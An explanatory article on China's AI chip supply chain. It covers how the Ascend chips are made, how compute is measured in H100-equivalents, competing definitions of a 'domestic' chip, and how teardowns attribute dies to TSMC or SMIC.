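# How much of China's AI compute is made abroad, and how to measure what China can make itself

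## The parts of an AI chip and who makes them

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. China gets many of these from Chinese companies, the largest of which is Huawei, and many others from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China has responded by trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Its progress depends on what Chinese factories produce, but published counts usually group chips by the company that sells them, which is rarely the manufacturer.

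A *designer*, such as Huawei or Nvidia, designs a chip's circuits and sells the chip under its own name. A *foundry* manufactures chips to the designer's plans. The leading foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan, and China's largest is SMIC. A third group of companies makes the memory, and a fourth may join the parts together. All four kinds of company help make the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025.

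### From design to finished chip

Design is the step in making the 910C that can most plausibly be called wholly Chinese. HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, did the work. Chip engineers need specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, and the leading packages come from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, which cannot supply Huawei because it is on a US trade blacklist. Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities have built their own tools instead, according to a teardown (a study that takes a finished chip apart) of a Huawei phone processor, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

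The plans then go to a foundry, which starts with a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project part of the circuit pattern onto it through a mask, etch the pattern into the surface and add new material. They repeat this layer by layer until copies of the same rectangular circuit cover the wafer. Sawing the wafer separates these rectangles, which are called *dies*. A *logic die* does the chip's calculations.

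The 910C contains two identical logic dies, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on Huawei's 384-chip computing system. Each die is large, at about 665 mm². CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that a wafer has room for 120 copies of the smaller, 456 mm² die in Huawei's first Ascend 910. The share of dies that work is the *yield*, which falls as dies get bigger because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect.

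Either TSMC or SMIC can make this die, and the finished chip has the same name either way. SMIC's dies are also made partly with foreign machines. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China can still import a type of lithography scanner from the Dutch company ASML that is good enough for this class of chip. They also describe Japanese toolmakers selling into China while stricter rules hold back their American rivals. Chinese substitutes exist, including some from SiCarrier, which Huawei created to copy foreign equipment.

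A logic die sits idle when data reaches it too slowly, so most leading AI chips carry *high-bandwidth memory*, or HBM. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory dies with wiring running vertically through it. The 910C has eight 16 GB stacks, for a total of 128 GB. The established suppliers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM in quantity in 2026, and it too relies on foreign tools.

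The last step is *packaging*. The logic dies and the HBM go side by side onto an interposer, usually a slab of silicon full of fine copper wiring, because thousands of connections have to fit between them. A single die cannot be much larger than about 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, so designers who want more silicon in one chip have to package several dies together. This is why the 910C has two logic dies. China is strong in packaging, as foreign companies have outsourced assembly to its firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. But the machines that thin, cut and bond stacked dies come largely from foreign firms such as DISCO of Japan and EV Group of Austria, and export controls do not restrict most of these machines.

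### Why TSMC is ahead of SMIC

A *process node* is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" no longer give the size of any one part of a transistor. In SMIC's N+3, a 7 nm-class process, the closest wires are 32.5 nm apart from centre to centre. Transistor density is a better guide. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. Nvidia's next chips will use TSMC's N3P, which reaches about 224 million, about twice the density of N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production.

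The gap comes mainly from lithography. TSMC prints its finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is too long to print such fine lines directly. Instead, it prints a coarser row of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines for every one printed. A second round leaves four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the narrow fins of N+3's transistors this way, starting with a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and ending with one that repeats every 32 nm.

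Each extra round adds processing steps, cost and chances for the layers to be misaligned. A process that matches N6 on density may therefore still cost more and be less efficient, and these disadvantages matter more for a large AI die than for a small phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in a Huawei phone. Three months later, the firm's *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips. Epoch AI, however, says the logic dies of Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, are made on N+3. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a process can be uneconomic by commercial standards and still produce chips for a buyer with few alternatives.

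In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, again told customers that mainland China would trail in process nodes "for a relatively long time". Huawei is responding by connecting more chips into larger systems.

### The 2020 cut-off and the Ascend 910B

Huawei used to be one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC made the first Ascend 910, released in 2019, on a 7 nm process. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to export American items to it. A foundry in Taiwan could still make Huawei's chips on American equipment.

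The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* describes a rule of 15 May 2020 that required foreign foundries to get a licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed, if they made them with certain US equipment. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production, until 14 September according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Commerce Department Targets Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions* (2020). The licence requirement depended on knowledge that the chips were going to Huawei, so in practice an order in another company's name could get past a foundry that did not look closely.

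Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 910B, appeared in technical documents in October 2022. Most observers thought SMIC made it, because Huawei was barred from using TSMC and SMIC had a 7 nm-class process. The chip's core count seemed to support this view. Huawei had cut the number of active processing cores from 30–32 in the first 910 to 20–25, which CSET read as a sign of poor yields or scarce capacity at SMIC.

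Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* used photographs of the silicon to compare the 910B with the original 910. The 910B's logic die measured 665.61 mm², against 456.25 mm² for the original, despite having fewer cores, and the article suggested that SMIC's process might be less dense. This was weak evidence because CSET had found that Huawei also gave each core a second vector unit and enlarged the die's main cache from 32 MB to 192 MB, and both changes take up space whoever makes the chip. The two accounts also disagreed on the process, which CSET identified as SMIC's N+2 and Tom's Hardware as its N+1. Teardowns later found TSMC dies in Ascend chips, including the 910C samples in Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

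The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. Patel and colleagues treat the dies as interchangeable, so the same pair can become two 910Bs or one 910C. The Ascend 950, which went into production in 2026, uses two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each, which cuts the total logic area from the 910C's roughly 1,330 mm² to about 800 mm². According to Epoch AI, Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, since they lose less to defects and Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for this chip. The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic die design. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory, and the 950DT, due in late 2026, has faster memory.

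### Measuring chips in H100-equivalents

A 910B and a 910C do different amounts of work, so adding up units says little about compute. Analysts convert them to a common scale, the *H100-equivalent* (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with one logic die and five HBM stacks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips:

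H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds must be measured in the same number format. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic and 989 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. The 910C does not support the usual 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares the two chips at 16 bits. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a range of 780 to 800 TFLOP/s for the 910C. The lower figure agrees with Xu's statement that 384 of the chips deliver up to 300,000 TFLOP/s, or 781 each. Using that lower figure, one 910C equals 780 ÷ 989 = 0.79 H100e, so 100,000 of them equal about 79,000 H100e.

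The 910C can also do 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, and its peak speed relative to an H100 is similar for that work. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper reports that each chip processes 6,688 tokens (word fragments) per second when reading prompts, or 4.45 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s. Dividing the first figure by the second implies a peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s, or 0.76 of an H100's.

| Chip | Logic dies | Memory | Peak speed on paper | H100e per chip |
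|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | one, about 665 mm² | up to 64 GB at 1.6 TB/s | 280–400 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 0.28–0.40 |
| Ascend 910C | two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB at 3.2 TB/s | 780–800 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 0.79–0.81 |
| Ascend 950PR | two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | two, about 400 mm² each | 144 GB at 4 TB/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 0.51 |

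By this measure the newer 950 counts for less than the 910C. Its two versions count the same, although the 950DT moves data to and from memory two and a half times as fast as the 950PR. The faster memory makes a large difference when a language model writes its answer, because the model has to fetch its stored parameters again and again, and memory speed limits how fast it can do so. Reading a prompt depends much less on memory speed, because the model does many calculations on each piece of data it fetches.

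The measure also leaves out software. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. Ascend's disadvantage varies with the task, however. For running a finished DeepSeek model, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports more output per unit of peak speed than published results on Nvidia's H100 and H800. Huawei ran that test itself, on a system its engineers had tuned for the purpose, so the result is better evidence of what Ascend chips can do than of what customers usually get from them.

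H100-equivalents also leave out reliability, since a chip that keeps failing has the same theoretical peak speed as one that never does. Advertised speeds also depend on which operations the designer counts. CSET traced a quarter of the advertised speed gain from the first 910 to the 910B to a change in what Huawei counted. H100-equivalents are still the most practical unit for adding up different chips, but they measure theoretical arithmetic capacity, which can be well above the useful work the chips do.

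They also don't show where the silicon was made. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called it a common misconception that the 910C is made in China. They described a Chinese-designed chip with Korean memory and mostly Taiwanese wafers, dependent on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. How much of the compute sold under Chinese names did Chinese factories produce, and how much could they produce without foreign parts?

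## Deciding what counts as domestic

How much of China's AI compute is made abroad depends on what makes a chip Chinese. Chips could be classified by the country they are in, the company that controls them, their designer, the foundry that made their logic dies, the maker of their memory, or the origin of the machines used to make them. The same chip can be domestic by some of these criteria and foreign by others. Most published figures use a single, unstated criterion, so two figures that seem to contradict each other may both be right.

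### Six tests and one formula

The same formula turns any of these tests into a share of compute:

share = Σ (n × h × t) ÷ Σ (n × h)

For each kind of chip, n is the number of chips, h is the H100e per chip, and t is 1 if the chip passes the test and 0 if not. Σ means adding up the results for every kind of chip. Setting t to 1 for chips from Chinese designers gives the *designer-based share*. Setting it to 1 for chips whose logic dies came from a foundry in mainland China gives the *foundry-based share*. The location, control, memory and equipment shares work the same way. A "kind" has to be narrower than a product name, because 910Cs with TSMC dies and 910Cs with SMIC dies need different values of t in the foundry-based share.

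Suppose a Chinese company uses 100,000 each of four chips. In Beijing it has Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. It also has Ascend 910Cs with TSMC dies and Ascend 950s with SMIC dies, both in mainland China. In Malaysia it rents Nvidia B200s, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts a B200 at about 2.5 H100e, and its figures for the H20 work out to 0.15. With the 910C at 0.79 and the 950 at 0.51, the fleet totals 15,000 + 79,000 + 51,000 + 250,000 = 395,000 H100e.

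| A chip counts as Chinese if... | H20 in Beijing | 910C, TSMC dies | 950, SMIC dies | B200 rented in Malaysia | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it sits in mainland China (location) | yes | yes | yes | no | 37% |
| a Chinese company controls its use (control) | yes | yes | yes | yes, while the rental lasts | 100% |
| a Chinese company designed it (designer) | no | yes | yes | no | 33% |
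| a mainland foundry made its logic dies (foundry) | no | no | yes | no | 13% |
| a Chinese company made its memory (memory) | no | no | depends on the supplier | no | 0% or 13% |
| only Chinese machines made it (equipment) | no | no | no | no | 0% |

The control test gives the highest share, and it is the right one for estimating what Chinese developers can train and run today. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they can use about 1 million H100e in data centres abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), which is more than a third of all the compute available to them. But the data centre's owner or a foreign government can end a rental, leaving the developer with only the chips that pass the location test. Neither test measures manufacturing, since a country with no chip factories could score 100% on both.

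The designer-based share measures commercial success. It rises when a customer buys a 910C instead of an H20, even if TSMC made the dies in both. The foundry-based share doesn't change in that case, so it is the better guide to what China would have left if foreign foundries stopped supplying it. It can still overstate China's independence, because a logic die from SMIC may be packaged with memory from South Korea, which is why memory needs a separate test.

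Hardly any advanced chip passes the equipment test, in China or anywhere else. TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines, so Taiwan's chips would fail a Taiwanese version of the test. A share that stays near zero for every country can't be used to track progress. Equipment matters more for future output than for past output, because SMIC can keep making dies with the foreign machines it already has, as long as it can maintain them, but a new factory needs new machines. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) describes China's target as widening from fabrication to the entire supply chain, including equipment.

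The domestic share depends almost as much on the denominator as on the test for what counts as domestic. In the example, leaving out the rented chips in Malaysia raises the designer-based share from 33% to 90% and the foundry-based share from 13% to 35%. Counting chips instead of H100e, with those chips still excluded, changes the two shares to 67% and 33%. Published figures also differ in whether they cover one year's shipments or all the chips in use.

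### Market shares count brands

Chinese suppliers held 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia held 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. The 41% can be reconstructed from a table of shipments in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Of about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and AMD 160,000. That leaves 1.64 million, or 41%, for Chinese companies, assuming that the small suppliers in the table's "other" row are all Chinese. Huawei shipped 812,000 of them and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, 265,000.

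The 41% is Chinese designers' share of chips, not of compute. It may well understate their share of compute, because the H20, the main chip Nvidia could legally sell in China, had a low rated speed. If all 2.2 million Nvidia chips were H20s, they would total 330,000 H100e. If all 812,000 Huawei chips were 910Cs, they would total about 640,000 H100e. Huawei would then account for 66% of the two companies' combined compute, compared with 27% of their chips.

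The real mix of chips was different. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought only about 1.5 million H20s in total before sales stopped in April 2025, so the 2.2 million must include many other Nvidia chips, unless one of the estimates is wrong. One smuggled B200 counts for as much compute as 17 H20s. Some of Huawei's chips were 910Bs, and if all of Huawei's chips had been 910Bs, at 0.28 H100e each, its share of compute would fall from 66% to 41%. Without a breakdown by model, nobody can precisely convert the published market share into a share of compute.

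But counting by brand overstates Chinese manufacturing. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, says that the Chinese designer Iluvatar still has chips made at TSMC, in compliance with export rules, and that Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese rivals, only began moving its wafer production to SMIC in 2025. Both companies are counted in the Chinese 41%. Yet the second Tom's Hardware article concludes that most new deployments in China use hardware "designed and produced domestically". Its shipment figures support the claim about design but don't show where the chips were made.

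ChinaTalk similarly describes one part of its total as chips that China "has produced domestically", but counts everything Chinese companies have sold in that part, including 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Its estimate of 904,000 H100e is reasonable for Chinese-designed compute, but it overstates Chinese production by the amount that came from TSMC.

Figures that use the same test can still differ widely. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of the market in 2026. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese chips to pass 50% of shipments that year, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026), which lists Huawei's and T-Head's chips among them. TrendForce's figure covers only "high-end" chips, which may explain part of the gap. Estimates for 2025 also differ. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's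 share at 40%, compared with 55% in the shipment table.

### What banks mean by self-sufficiency

The term "self-sufficiency rate" suggests a measure of what China makes for itself. Index.vn reported that Morgan Stanley put China's rate for AI chips at 33% in 2024 and forecast 76% for 2030. Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China?* (2025) summarised research in which the bank expected the rate to rise to 50%. Chan and colleagues now forecast 86% for 2030.

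The 2024 figure looks very much like a brand count. Bernstein estimated Nvidia's market share that year at 66%, which leaves 34% for everyone else. The match isn't proof, because the two banks may have used different methods. But Chan and colleagues also use "domestic" to mean designed by a Chinese company, since they expect Iluvatar to benefit from domestic substitution partly because it has access to TSMC.

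The forecasts do involve manufacturing. Index.vn reports that Morgan Stanley expects China's output on processes of 12 nm and below to grow from about 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 to 50,000 in 2030, with yields improving to around 50%. If Chinese designers lose access to TSMC, the number of chips they can sell will depend on mainland foundries, and the designer-based and foundry-based shares will converge. A high rate in 2030 could therefore mean real self-sufficiency in logic dies, even though the 33% for 2024 did not. The rise between the two years would then understate the growth of Chinese manufacturing, because a designer-based rate doesn't change when a Chinese designer moves an order from TSMC to SMIC.

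A table of estimated chip costs in the Morgan Stanley report comes closer to a foundry test. It includes an "import cost markup" of 20% for the Ascend 910B and 910C and zero for the 950PR. The markup appears to depend on where the logic die is made, not where the memory is made. Cambricon's MLU580 and MLU590 each have 96 GB of the same type of HBM, but the markup is zero for the MLU580, which has locally made wafers, and 20% for the MLU590. The bank's analysts seem to treat the 910C as an import when estimating its cost and as a domestic chip when discussing the market.

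### The government's total counts what is installed

China's National Data Administration reported 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025 (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOP/s), the second-largest total in the world, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Xinhua's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) adds that the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and gives it alongside the number of server racks in use nationwide. The total counts chips by location, including all of an H20's computing power if it is in Beijing but excluding a rented B200 in Malaysia, and it isn't broken down by designer or foundry.

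At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the official total converts to:

1,590,000 × 1,000 ÷ 989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

That is close to the roughly 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's estimates imply for chips inside China. But the conversion is uncertain because Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, for calculations in which half the values are zeros. Chan and colleagues use this higher speed in their table, which lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s. If the Chinese total includes such speeds, the true figure is lower, possibly as low as 0.8 million H100e.

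The official series also rises faster than new chips alone can easily explain. The research institute CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for the middle of 2025, again in 16-bit arithmetic. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, so the total doubled in six months, while the number of racks in use grew by 27%, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. Newer chips fit more compute into a rack, but the six-month increase is about 810,000 H100e, more than all of Huawei's 2025 shipments would provide even if every chip were a 910C. Part of the increase may come from differences in what the two bodies counted.

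Figures for 2024 are even further apart. The Fujian provincial government (2025) repeats an industry ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS for the end of that year, while the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, as the journalist 谷 reported. An eightfold gap must come from a difference in definition, perhaps in the precision of the arithmetic. Comparing the ministry's 90 EFLOPS with the 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest that China's AI compute grew almost eighteenfold in a year. The ministry's own total was 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

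### How official rules assign origin

Governments also need working definitions of a domestic chip, and they choose ones that suit their purposes. Chinese cities want data centres to stop relying on American suppliers. According to a Nikkei report that TrendForce summarised, Shanghai is aiming for 70% domestic chips in its data centres by 2027, Beijing is aiming for full independence by the same year, and Guiyang wants 90% of the chips in new facilities to come from Chinese suppliers. Gill (2025), in *China To Counter Nvidia Reliance With AI Chip Self-Sufficiency Targets For 2027*, cites Nikkei's definition, under which the targets cover chips that Chinese companies have designed *or* manufactured.

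The "or" makes this test lenient. A 910C with TSMC dies passes because Huawei designed it, so a city could reach its target with chips from Taiwan. Reaching the target would be evidence of what the city bought, not of what Chinese factories can make. Energy subsidies also encourage purchases of domestic chips. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, data centres can get these subsidies for using domestic chips, which are less energy efficient.

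US export law reaches much further, because its purpose is to control technology wherever it ends up. *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the November 2024 version from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, sets out when American rules apply to goods made abroad. An advanced AI chip is covered if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory in which some essential machine is itself such a product. Second, it must be going to China or another listed country, or to a company headquartered in one of a narrower group of countries that includes China, wherever that company operates. Testing machines count as essential, so one American-derived tester can bring a whole factory's output under the rules. Sales covered by the rules can still be legal, because some need no licence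 and others can get one.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025) applies this reasoning to Chinese chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance or service goods that they know are involved in an export violation. BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes are covered. It argued that a designer needs a licence to send its plans to the foundry, and that the foundry needs one to send the chips back. If nobody obtained those licences, making the chip probably broke US rules. BIS's first announcement went further than the guidance, which warns that using Ascend chips "risks" a violation. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quoted the announcement as treating their use "anywhere in the world" as a violation.

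The guidance covers advanced chips from Chinese designers "whether such chips are themselves produced within or outside the PRC". A 910C with TSMC dies therefore carries the same legal risk as one with SMIC dies, and a chip's presence on the BIS list is not evidence of who made it. The equipment test can still matter legally, since in the US government's view a die that SMIC made in Shanghai for a Chinese customer can be subject to American law because of the machines or software used to make it.

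China's customs rule comes closest to a foundry test. In April 2025, as China and the United States raised tariffs on each other, importers needed to know whether a chip designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese one counted as American. The state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association answered in an urgent notice on 11 April, citing customs regulations. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) states in English that an integrated circuit's origin is the place where its wafer was fabricated, whether or not the circuit has been packaged.

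Under the principle, as translated in Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market*, a chip's origin depends on a change in its four-digit tariff code. Fabrication confers origin because it turns a blank silicon wafer into an integrated circuit, which has a different code. Packaging doesn't, because a packaged circuit keeps the code of an unpackaged one. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* explains that AMD and Qualcomm chips made by TSMC therefore count as Taiwanese and avoid China's tariffs on American goods. The rule penalises chips made in the United States, and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that it was likely to help Chinese foundries.

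By the same logic, an H20 is Taiwanese, and so is a TSMC die that Huawei packages into a 910C in China. But the notice covers import declarations, so it can't be used to count the chips that SMIC makes and sells in China. It also refers to a single wafer fabrication plant, while an AI chip with HBM contains silicon from at least two, often in different countries. It also depends on importers declaring the right plant, which someone who obtained TSMC dies through a front company would have strong reason not to do.

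## Establishing where a die was made

When import paperwork is unreliable, laboratories can often tell where a die was made from its physical features, because each foundry builds transistors and wiring to its own dimensions. To do a teardown of an AI chip, a laboratory buys the circuit board it sits on, opens the package and examines the dies inside under a microscope.

### How a laboratory identifies a foundry

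The first clues are the codes printed on the outside of a package, which can show who sold the part and the week it was packaged. In a phone with Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor, Ahmad and Wagner found a CXMT memory package dated week 45 of 2025. A date code gives only the latest date the dies inside could have been made, because they may have been stored for years before packaging.

Opening a chip's package shows how many dies it holds, and these can have different makers. The first Ascend 910 had a logic die, an input/output die, four memory stacks and two blank dies. Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor may combine dies from two foundries. An enthusiast who took one apart reportedly found processing dies made on TSMC's 5 nm process and an input/output die from SMIC, but TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) treated the foundry as an open question. A finding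 that TSMC made a chip therefore needs to specify which die.

Photographs of a die show its floor plan, including the number of cores and the size of the caches. The designer determines most of this, so the photographs of the 910B in Tom's Hardware couldn't show who manufactured it.

Slices through the die are much more informative. Ahmad and Wagner cut the Kirin 9030 in two perpendicular directions and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. They measured *pitches*, the distances between repeated features such as fins (the ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current), gates (which switch the current on and off) and wires. They also measured the *cell height*, the height of the standard blocks that designers assemble into circuits. Designers choose how to arrange the blocks, but the foundry's process largely fixes the blocks' dimensions.

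Measurements are hard to interpret without a known chip for comparison, so Ahmad and Wagner also took apart a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6. The table gives their results in nanometres. The pitches for N+2, SMIC's previous process, are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Feature | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| Cell height | 240 | 252 | 228 |
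| Pitch of the lowest wires (M0) | about 40 | about 40 | 32.5 |
| Pitch of the next layer of wires (M1) | 57 | 42 | 38 |

Gate pitch alone can't distinguish N6 from N+3, but the two processes also differ in their M1 wires. N6 has one wire per gate, while both SMIC processes fit three wires into the space of two gates. TSMC used the same three-to-two ratio on N7+, the process behind the first Ascend 910, so an analyst who finds it in an Ascend die needs several measurements that agree to identify the foundry.

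Traces of the manufacturing method also help identify where a die was made. The lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with two successive rounds of pattern doubling. N6 has a looser pitch, so it needs only one round. A foundry with EUV machines would have little reason to use the harder two-round method.

Errors are easy to make at this scale. On N6, Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 43 nm in a wiring layer where it is normally about 40 nm, probably because wires were sparse in the area they sampled. The same layer on N+2 has a pitch of about 42 nm, so the error was larger than the difference between the two foundries' pitches. Another slice seemed to show an unusual logic circuit, but X-ray analysis showed that they had cut through neighboring memory cells.

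TechInsights, the Canadian firm that long dominated this business, followed a similar order when it analyzed the Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone. Distinctive features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. Early measurements showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm but coarser than 5 nm, and the gate, fin and wire pitches then narrowed it to 7 nm, specifically SMIC's N+2 process. TechInsights sells the detailed evidence to subscribers, so most people who cite its findings can't check them.

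### A laptop chip from 2020

Late in 2023 Huawei launched the Qingyun L540, a laptop with a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9006C. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* attributed the processor to TSMC "with high confidence". The die had the same wiring layers and process as the Kirin 9000, an older Huawei phone chip made by TSMC, and the two chips' packages were similar. Industry experts speculated instead that SMIC had reached 5 nm despite US sanctions, according to the trade journal AJOT.

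The date code on the laptop's processor was week 35 of 2020, at the end of August. That was about two weeks before the deadline for TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, and about two years before analysts reported SMIC shipping even 7 nm chips. The laptop was new, but its processor had been in storage for about three years. A recent launch date is therefore poor evidence that a chip was made recently, particularly if the company is known to stockpile chips.

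### TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B and 910C

In October 2024 sources told Bloomberg that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) said the firm had taken apart "at least one" of Huawei's top accelerators. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights had bought an Atlas 300T A2 card and ground down its processor. TechInsights could compare that processor with two chips it had already studied. One was the first 910, made on TSMC's N7+ and covered in TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, and the other was the Kirin 9000s, made on SMIC's N+2.

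heise online considered three explanations. Huawei might have stored the dies since 2020, as it had with the laptop chips. TSMC might still be making them, perhaps for a third party. Or SMIC might have copied TSMC's technology so closely that a laboratory couldn't tell them apart. Huawei and TSMC both said they had done no business with each other since September 2020, and Huawei denied ever having brought the 910B to market.

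TSMC's response made it unlikely that the chip was a copy. The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that TSMC had notified the US government of one of its chips in a Huawei product. The person described it as one chip within a multi-chip system. The chip could still have been in storage since 2020, a possibility that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised at the time.

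Heise online questioned the third-party explanation, arguing that TSMC would have recognised a chip ordered through a front company unless the 910B was very different from the 910. Huawei's changes to the die's size, cores and cache make an oversight at TSMC more plausible, though they don't show that TSMC checked its customer carefully.

The next teardown was of the 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received the chip and finished its first analyses. In October Bloomberg reported that multiple samples contained TSMC logic dies. A repost of the full article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the restricted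 companies. Neither statement rules out a purchase through an intermediary.

TSMC replied that the 910C appeared to be made with the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die". Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* also quotes TSMC as saying that production and shipments "have been halted since then". TSMC thus came close to admitting that it was making the die until 2024, which rules out the theory that all the dies were made before the 2020 cut-off.

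The claim that none of the dies were newer is less certain. TSMC had a strong interest in saying so, and a die made from the same masks in 2025 would look much the same under a microscope. The teardown is good evidence of who made the dies, but the evidence for their age comes mainly from TSMC's records. A package date wouldn't help much, since Huawei could have packaged an old die in 2025.

### The same methods point to SMIC

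TechInsights has found TSMC silicon in some Huawei chips and SMIC silicon in others. When the Kirin 9030 appeared in the Mate 80 phones in 2025, observers disagreed on whether its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. SMIC had not published a plan naming such processes. In December, TechInsights identified the process as SMIC's N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions, and found it much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5 nm processes.

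Ahmad and Wagner, working in a different laboratory, reached the same conclusion about the foundry in June 2026. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* then reconstructed how SMIC makes the chip, including the set of masks. Because the two laboratories agree, this is the best-supported attribution of any recent Huawei chip to SMIC. But the chip is a phone processor of about 140 mm², so the finding doesn't show that SMIC made a particular Ascend.

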